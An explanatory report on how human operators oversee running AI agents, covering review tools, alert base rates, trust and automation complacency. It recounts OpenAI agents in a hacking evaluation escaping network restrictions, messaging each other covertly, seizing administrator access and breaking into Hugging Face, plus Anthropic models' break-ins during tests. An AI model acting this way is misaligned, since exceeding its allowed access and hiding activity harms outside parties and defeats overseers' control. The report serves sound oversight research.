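# Reviewing running AI systems under time pressure: how urgency, fatigue and trust affect human operators

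## What does an operator of running AI systems have to review?

Many AI systems now work for hours without further instructions from a person. They write software, run experiments, test other AI systems and train new ones. An operator is someone responsible for watching these systems and able to pause or stop them. Operators may be software developers with a dozen programs open at one desk, or members of a company's response team handling an incident. The work is usually uneventful, but occasionally something goes wrong and the operator has a few minutes to decide which of many systems to stop, which to leave alone and which to review first.

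An operator watches running processes, meaning any AI work in progress that a person can pause or stop. These include training jobs, which adjust a model by feeding it data, and evaluation runs, which test a model on a set of tasks. AI agents are harder to watch than either. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a command line, web browser or email account, gets the result and plans again, until the task ends or someone interrupts.

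*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing an agent thoroughly beforehand nor checking its finished work is enough. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and most organisations can't afford to test long sequences. Checking the finished output misses some errors and can't restore a deleted database. After break-ins by its own models during tests, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded that real-time monitoring of the logs would have surfaced the problem sooner, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s broader review found more AI agent escape incidents*.

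### What the operator sees and can do

An operator's screen usually shows a list of sessions, with a line for each running process. The operator also receives alerts, which are automatic notices that something may be wrong, and approval prompts, in which an agent asks a person to allow one action before carrying it out. Logs contain the full record of what each process did, and the log of one long session can run to hundreds of pages.

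An operator can read what a process is doing, which doesn't affect the process but takes the operator a lot of effort. The operator can also pause the process, and this need not lose any work. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the company's toolkit for building agents halts a run when an action needs approval and later resumes it from the saved state. Other options are to stop the process entirely, to let it continue with restrictions, such as no internet access, or to escalate the decision to somebody with more knowledge or authority.

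Stopping an agent may not end all the work it started or undo what it has done. An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them part of the task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, warn that sub-agents can keep running unseen after somebody ends the agent that launched them, unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. They also want reviewers to be able to roll back what an agent has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful and cautions that a kill switch or a rollback may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

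A stop button is also not much use to operators who cannot tell what they are stopping. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) concluded in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and intervention in time. A stop button alone meets only one of these four requirements.

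### Three kinds of review

Operators review running processes in three ways, which differ mainly in what happens while the operator is deciding.

When an operator approves single actions, the process waits for each answer. Inspect, the software the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to run evaluations, has a mode for this. Under the simplest policy in UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, when a model under test issues a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), the command appears on a person's screen, and the person can approve it, reject it or end that test item. A more selective policy sends shell and Python commands to a person and lets everything else through, such as reading a file. This option exists because, according to the guide, approving every action gets tedious. Tedium is also a safety problem, because people who see too many harmless prompts begin to approve without reading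 (approval fatigue). *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review can get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure.

Watching many processes at once is a different job because they continue while the operator looks elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a screen for this called agent view. Before agent view, according to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, operators had a row of terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to deal with next. The sample screen in *Manage multiple agents with agent view* shows a small video-game project. One session is waiting for the operator to decide whether the player should get a double jump or a wall climb. Another is adding collision checks, and a third is drawing animation frames. Listed below them are a finished title screen and a set of sound effects. The operator answers the question and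 may open one of the other sessions.

The screen makes that easy, but it has limits. Its states are working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped. These describe only progress, so an agent that is deleting the wrong files still shows as "working". The line of text on each row comes from a small AI model or from the session's own recent output, so an operator who reads only the list is relying on an AI's description of the work. Sub-agents don't get their own rows, so one line can represent several agents. Anthropic advises that reading the session's latest message is usually enough, without opening the transcript. That is probably right for low-stakes work such as a video game.

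In an emergency, an operator has to find the harmful processes quickly in a long list, where some have finished and others may still be running. In 2026 Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of evaluation runs for cases like the break-ins mentioned above. Reading them at a minute each would have taken one person more than a year of forty-hour weeks. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it gave the search to an AI agent. The agent found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI, which was running its own search, told ITPro that it was prioritising by the type and severity of the impact on outside parties.

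Some oversight happens before the system starts running. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work. They found that the developers set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it, as well as monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week, so they were experienced users. Even they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some, for example, treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

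### Hits, misses and false alarms

A check, such as a test result, an alert or an operator's glance at a log, can have four outcomes. It can catch a real problem (a hit), fail to catch one (a miss), flag something harmless (a false alarm) or leave something harmless alone (a correct pass).

In a hypothetical case, an operator has 1,000 running processes, and 20 of them have a real problem. A monitoring tool flags 90% of those 20 and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest.

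| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 18 hits | 2 misses | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 false alarms | 931 correct passes | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are real, a little over one in four. This happens even though the tool is working properly, because harmless processes so outnumber bad ones that a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are hits. The share of real alerts falls further as problems become rarer. With only 2 bad processes in the 1,000, the same tool would raise about 50 false alarms for its one or two hits.

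When the tool raises no alert, it is right 931 times out of 933. But a tool that never raised an alert would be correct on 980 of the 1,000 processes, compared with 949 for the working tool. So a long run of quiet, correct days mostly shows that problems are rare. The operator needs to know what share of real problems the tool catches, which is 18 out of 20 here. Operators can't see this in daily work because nothing appears on the screen when the tool misses a problem.

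Adjusting the tool reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more sensitive setting might catch the two missed problems, but it would add false alarms to a list of alerts that already takes more than five and a half hours to read at five minutes each. A stricter setting would produce fewer alerts but miss more problems. The operator's own decisions have the same four possible outcomes. Stopping a harmless training job is a false alarm that wastes computing time, and approving a harmful command is a miss.

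### Trust and reliance

Whether the operator looks at any of the 933 silent processes depends a good deal on trust. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on pilots, ships' crews, factory operators and others who work with automatic systems, gives the standard account. It distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that a tool will do its job when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which means acting on the tool's output or leaving alone what it does not flag.

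Trust makes people more likely to rely on automation, but other factors matter too. Lee and See mention operators who trust a piece of automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Time pressure can also lead people to rely on a tool they don't much trust. An operator with 67 alerts and twenty minutes may follow the tool's ranking because there is no time to do anything else, which looks the same to an observer as confidence in the tool.

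Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. People who trust a tool too much rely on it where they should not. In Lee and See's example, the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to turn down useful help. Some paper mill operators, for example, rejected the automatic controllers that their employers had installed.

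Trust is well placed when it matches how reliable the tool is for the task at hand. Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See consider its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in ability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a tool that catches half of all problems about as much as one that catches nearly all of them. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment, rather than to the tool in general. Suppose a monitor is excellent at spotting agents that delete files and poor at spotting agents that report false results. An operator who rates it "pretty good" overall will trust it too much on false results and perhaps too little on deleted files.

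These distinctions are still in use. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) discusses them for coding assistants. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats trusting a fallible agent too much and trusting a reliable one too little as two causes of the same oversight failure, and recommends showing supervisors an agent's track record. The record helps only if it includes misses, which someone has to look for.

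### More activity than people can read

An operator running one agent could manage most of this. But Anthropic reports that early users of agent view were increasing the number of sessions they ran at once, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* starts from the premise that one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents that never stops. Review is harder still when agents work fast or are connected to other agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* singles out these connections as a practical obstacle to oversight. Problems can also go undetected for days. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI's agents had been inside another company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

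Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the general condition in which agents act faster and at greater scale than the people overseeing them can keep up with. The activity compounds with the number of agents. Even twenty agents that each ask for approval every ten minutes send one operator 120 prompts an hour, which leaves thirty seconds for each prompt if the operator works without breaks. With forty agents, the operator has fifteen seconds for each.

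In Reid and colleagues' account, reviewers then come to over-trust the automated output and stop keeping their own picture of the task. As requests repeat, they check each one less carefully, until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over the years they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. These changes can be hard to notice, because an operator who approves everything at a glance has an empty queue and, by most measures of throughput, looks like the best reviewer on the team. Saturation can therefore be well under way before any failure gets through.

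When several agents share a task, the reasoning behind a decision is spread across their separate logs. Even with enough time to read every log, a reviewer may find each step sensible and still not know why the group acted as it did.

Reid and colleagues mainly propose treating reviewing capacity as a budget. An organisation sets a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, then tracks how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. The proposal is sensible, but Reid and colleagues give no figure for the limit and report no trial on working operators, and the mechanisms behind it come from earlier research on people and automation.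 It also costs money. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth deploying. An organisation that bought agents to save labour therefore has a reason to set the limit too high.

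## What happened when responders had to decide quickly?

On Saturday 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into a warning about an evaluation run and advised letting the run continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into another company. In August 2012, by contrast, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, could see almost at once that their trading system was going wrong, tried to repair it while it was running, and made it worse. Documents from both cases show what the responders saw and did, sometimes to the minute, but much less of what they were thinking.

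### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, partly to learn what safeguards they would need. The test, ExploitGym, ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Between May and July, agents in this test and in earlier training runs got around the internet restrictions, passed information to one another and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of what outsiders know about how people responded comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

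In June, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required". OpenAI's report covers this advice in one sentence and gives no reasons for it.

The tool correctly raised an alert, but the responders misjudged it. They identified the right run and much of what was happening in it, but missed that the agents already had administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI's investigators later dated that access to 26 June, the day before the alert.

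### Repair and restart

Heavy activity by the agents knocked the service out late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, a monitoring alert prompted this, but according to its timeline, responders noticed odd activity as they restored the service. This time they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI told the service's developer, JFrog, about the flaw that day, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

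The repair was fast and fairly thorough, but the responders had treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software and had closed the way in that they knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, the company did not yet understand what the agents' communication and internet access meant for containment. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the agents' messages from the live service.

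In late May, an internal OpenAI team had watched an agent use the message system and had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The responders of 27 June had also seen the messages. But the leaders in charge of detection and response on 5 July did not know that the message system existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI does not explain where the information stopped being passed on. The decision to restart the evaluations was based on less information than the company as a whole had.

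The agents got into Hugging Face between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just repaired. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a difficult response. An AI-based system for sorting security signals pointed responders to the intrusion, and they then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to a model they could run on their own machines and finished in hours what they estimate would usually take days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

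Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

### Ten days to stop everything

OpenAI's responders learned the truth only after another alert, about unusual use of internal accounts. The shutdown that followed took much longer than the decision to start it.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened on the responders' side |
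|---|---|
| 19, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool alerts staff |
| 19, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | They connect the activity to Hugging Face, block ExploitGym from running at all and sharply cut the research environment's internet access |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach |
| 23 | Staff report that all work with the family of models involved has stopped, and lock down the model files |
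| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it |
| 29 | Staff find one more checkpoint from the same family and shut it down |

The report's introduction dates initial containment to 20 July, but on OpenAI's timeline the first stops came the evening before, about five and a half hours after the alert. On the same timeline, 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, were exposed between the alert and the first stop. The report gives no detail on how the responders spent those hours, beyond investigating, so it is hard to judge whether they could have moved faster. They did stop the runs before they knew of any link to Hugging Face.

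By then responders had to do more than end the runs. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

The checkpoint of 29 July, a saved copy of a model from some point in its training, had little traffic, and staff found it six days after the report that everything was off. An operator who has to stop many processes quickly and sorts them by activity will find a quiet one last. That may be what happened here, though OpenAI does not explain the delay. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or test, which suggests that its responders had no such tool in July. It also plans to set out who has the authority to pause or end an activity, and expects paged staff to pause one if they cannot rule out a real problem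 within 30 minutes.

### Judging the June decision in hindsight

Hindsight makes it easy to blame the on-call staff for letting the breach happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the late-May sighting and the June alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates what the company admitted. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which might or might not have prevented the breach.

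Stopping the June run would have ended the activity in that run, but it would not have closed the flaw that the agents used in July, which nobody knew about. OpenAI would probably have run ExploitGym again anyway, since it did so on 7 July after a much more serious finding. But a stop might have led somebody to look harder and find the takeover of the shared service eight days sooner, or to connect the June messages with what the other team had seen in May. I would put more weight on the second possibility if there were any sign that the two groups were in contact, but there is none. The published evidence doesn't settle whether stopping the run would have changed what happened later.

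OpenAI maintains that its newer monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach (more than 30 hours, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). But staff did get an alert on 27 June, and they investigated it.

We also don't know why the on-call staff advised as they did. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, but OpenAI has published nothing about staffing, hours or workload, so there is no evidence that the team was tired or short-handed. There is some evidence that executives were in a hurry. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* article, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried about poor monitoring during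 tests. According to the article, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such reports seriously. The exchange was about testing in general, not the June alert, and nothing connects it to the on-call staff's advice.

Judging the June advice fairly would also require knowing how many alerts of this kind OpenAI's staff handled that summer and how many turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not released. A security tool that monitors a hacking test will flag some activity that is part of the test. If nearly all such alerts were harmless, the advice may have followed a policy that was right most of the time and badly wrong once. If many pointed to real trouble, the advice looks much worse.

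Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that its systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that in each case "evaluations were allowed to continue" (Casar, 2026). This is accurate for June, but for July he leaves out that responders took the affected service down, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw before the tests resumed. The decision to restart still turned out badly, but the responders had reason to think their repairs had fixed something.

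Casar's complaint about the evidence is stronger. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident from outside, but Casar objected that they had only six days of supervised access and could examine nothing after 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, their work concentrated on how the agents collaborated during the days around the breach. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings in OpenAI's report, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. So far, the only account of what OpenAI's own staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

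### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was an order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the various exchanges. The fullest official account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

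The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written new code to take part. It began installing the code on 27 July, a few of the router's eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. The missed server still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the part of the program that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. If the old function ran again, it would keep sending orders for shares the customer had already received.

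At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending automatic emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented what followed. That may be right, since the emails named the faulty function and the first arrived about an hour and a half before the market opened. But the SEC does not report how many other automatic emails the same people received, so it's not clear how much these would have stood out.

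When trading started, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff noticed straight away that a large number of shares was building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to customers' orders. Their screen showed positions but not the limits on them, so staff had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. The screen raised no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave wrong figures. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

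The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which sent even more orders to the market.

The SEC does not give the team's reasoning, but they probably suspected the new code because it had just gone into use, and undoing the latest change is a normal first step when software breaks. The new code was fine, though, and the fault was on the one server that did not have it. The emails that named Power Peg were still in people's inboxes, but the SEC found that nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

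In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or around $10 million for every minute the router stayed connected. The SEC does not separate the losses caused by the original fault from those caused by the attempted repair, so the cost of the wrong diagnosis is unknown.

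Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls, so its order focuses on the controls that Knight lacked. One criticism was that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one of its trading groups, but none for the router.

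### Waving an alert through and acting on the wrong diagnosis

OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the right process but underestimated it, so more urgency might have helped them. Knight's staff knew they were in trouble but were wrong about the cause. More urgency would probably not have helped them, because they were already acting as fast as they could.

Stopping a system usually takes less knowledge than repairing it. Disconnecting Knight's router would have stopped the orders whether the new code, the old code or bad data was causing them. Removing the new code could only work if the new code was the cause. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs before they understood most of what had happened. They had already known enough to stop a run on 27 June, since they had traced the alert to a particular one.

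Stopping can be expensive. Knight's router handled at least one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and anyone who disconnected it at the opening for a minor fault would have had to answer to customers and managers. Interrupting an evaluation mostly wastes computing time and causes delay, so the case for a precautionary stop was stronger at OpenAI in June, where nobody felt it was needed, than it would have been at Knight for a fault of unknown size. But the size of Knight's problem was visible within minutes, and by then staying connected was far more dangerous than disconnecting.

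The two cases also differ in time pressure. At Knight, the losses grew while people watched. In June 2026, as far as anyone has shown, the on-call staff had no deadline for their decision, and the harm to Hugging Face was still two weeks away. The June decision is therefore weak evidence about how urgency affects judgement, but better evidence that a person can investigate an alert, understand much of it and still let it go.

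Afterwards, both companies tended to fix only the immediate fault. OpenAI closed the flaw it had found on 5 July and restarted the tests, and the agents found another. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks was still using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added a line to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and the router failed ten months later.

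## Why do people miss faults in a system that usually works?

Knight Capital's staff received 97 automatic emails naming the faulty function before the market opened, but they generally didn't read messages of that kind. People who work with a system that rarely fails often stop looking for signs that it has failed. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly in simulations of aircraft and industrial plants, and they use two terms for it.

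Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually worked. An operator who hasn't opened an agent's log for a month because the agent has never caused trouble may be complacent. Automation bias means relying on a tool's advice, or on its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. An operator who stops a healthy training job on a monitoring tool's recommendation, without looking at the job, shows automation bias. The two overlap when an operator doesn't look because a tool raised no alert.

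### How checking declines

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on these two problems, which researchers had mostly treated as separate. They argued that both depend on where people direct their attention.

One model begins with an operator who has several tasks and can't attend to all of them. The automated task is the obvious one to neglect because a machine is already doing it. How much the operator neglects it depends on how reliable and consistent the automation is, the operator's attitude to machines, and how much other work there is.

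The operator may then stop looking at the underlying information, such as an agent's log, or may look at it without taking it in. The operator's understanding of the process then goes out of date. This usually does no harm, because the automation is working. If the automation fails in the meantime, the operator misses problems the tool doesn't flag (errors of omission) and follows wrong advice it gives (errors of commission).

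The model also includes a feedback loop, in which each skipped check that leads to nothing bad makes skipping the next one seem a little safer. Operators can check less and less over months without ever deciding to. A failure that the operator notices lowers trust and brings the checks back. But if nobody notices a failure, the system still appears to be working normally, so trust doesn't fall. In the earlier example of 1,000 running processes, the two problems that the monitoring tool missed would, if anything, have made the operator more relaxed.

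### Experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms

The experiment that started this research had already found two of the conditions in the model. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simplified aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

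After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the changeable one. In a version where monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very well, however reliable the system was. So participants could spot the failures, and stopped doing so only when other work competed for their attention. Operators of AI agents nearly always have other work. The main comparison was between steady and changeable automation, rather than good and bad, so people may stop checking a tool whose record is predictable even if it isn't excellent.

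The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied tools that also tell people what to do. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

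| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid left out | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the total score by five points, but students who had it missed about 40% of the events it failed to report, compared with only 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed nearly two thirds of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or the map.

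These students did not overestimate the aid. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was 81%. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted it slightly too little but relied on it far too much. Telling operators that a tool is imperfect may therefore change little, since these students already believed it. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

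People who follow bad advice may have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or they may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka ran three more studies in which people read short scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant. Each scenario gave the computer's recommendation and the gauge reading side by side, and stated how reliable each was. When the two conflicted, people went with the more reliable source, and they did not favour the computer as such in any of the studies. The students in the simulator had therefore probably not looked at the contrary evidence.

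In the car and nuclear scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing. People tended to act, especially when doing nothing could be disastrous. Many chose to shut down the reactor even when it was the less reliable source that recommended it. These choices were hypothetical and had no real consequences, though, and OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 tended not to act.

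Wrong advice seems to do more harm than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people run a simulated plant, some with an aid that helped them diagnose faults. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, and people with it were faster and more accurate than people without it. Then, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. The group that got no advice took longer and was somewhat less accurate, while the group that got wrong advice lost much more accuracy.

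This experiment is closer than Skitka's to an operator's situation, because people saw the system work reliably before it first failed. It also suggests that a monitoring tool can do more damage by confidently naming the wrong process, or giving the wrong reason for an alert, than by going down. In a later talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

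### Rare problems are harder to find

An operator who looks may still miss the problem, because real problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures made from overlapping, see-through photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain what the searcher is looking for.

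The effect also occurs in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a city hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers remained rare. Later, six radiologists read all 100 cases together. According to WBUR (2011), they missed 12% of the cancers, whereas radiologists in routine work had missed 30% of the same cancers. Wolfe told the station that the 30% rate did not reflect the hospital's usual performance, because the set included many difficult cases. The two rates can still be compared because the X-rays were identical.

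Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. It distinguished sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from harmless clutter, from the decision criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people needed far more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can happen when journals favor striking findings.

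Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory that rarity can also affect how long people search before they conclude that nothing is there. Some misses come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that searchers got into a rhythm of quick "no" answers and often realised their mistake at once. When they could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. But in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, searchers who could correct themselves still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. Haste therefore accounts for some of the effect in simple pictures, but less of it in the complicated material that professionals inspect.

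People are even worse at finding very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. The less often an item appeared, the less likely players were to find it when it did, and their detection of the rarest items was extremely poor. One kind of problem can be very rare even when problems as a whole are not.

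### One harmful process among hundreds

Suppose one of 500 running processes is harmful, and the monitoring tool from the earlier example checks them all. The tool flags 90% of real problems and 5% of harmless processes, so it will raise about 26 alerts, of which at most one is real. The operator reading those alerts is therefore looking for a problem with a prevalence of about 4%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected were between 2% and 5%.

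If this operator missed 30% of the real problems they were shown, as the radiologists did in routine work, the tool and the operator together would catch the harmful process only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). The 30% comes from X-rays, and a log is a long text that takes several minutes to read, so the true figure could be quite different. The tendency to miss more problems when they are rare is more likely to carry over, because it comes from what people expect to find and not from their eyesight.

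An operator who skips the alerts and spot-checks the 474 or so silent processes is much less likely to find the harmful one. There is only about one chance in ten that it is among them, so the operator will find nothing in nearly every check, and each fruitless check encourages the operator to do fewer.

The kind of feedback operators get may matter too. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger in experiments where people learned after each item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Operators working through alerts get similar feedback, because a harmless alert usually turns out to be harmless within minutes, while nobody reports a miss. Without feedback, the effect has been weaker, and in some sorting tasks it has reversed. As examples of a category became rarer, people began to count milder cases as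 belonging to it. A reviewer who gets no feedback might therefore start to report harmless oddities.

### Experts and practice

Most volunteers in the early simulator studies were students or other non-professionals, but trained people have not done better on the whole. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave professional pilots of modern airliners opportunities for both kinds of error in a simulator, and the pilots made both. Some also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about what responders recall after an incident.

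In another experiment, described in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a third of the pilots kept using an automatic system the whole time it was failing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

Skitka's second simulator experiment supports the point about teams. Pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring. But the second student also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment tested a busy colleague rather than a dedicated checker. Telling students about the two errors beforehand led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events.

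Training and experience don't protect people from the low-prevalence effect either. The radiologists in the breast X-ray study were specialists, and Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in airport staff who had just completed their training (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the experiments they combined. A difference may still exist, but there is little reason to expect experienced operators to be immune.

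Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, but they also produced more false alarms.

### When checking rarely is the right policy

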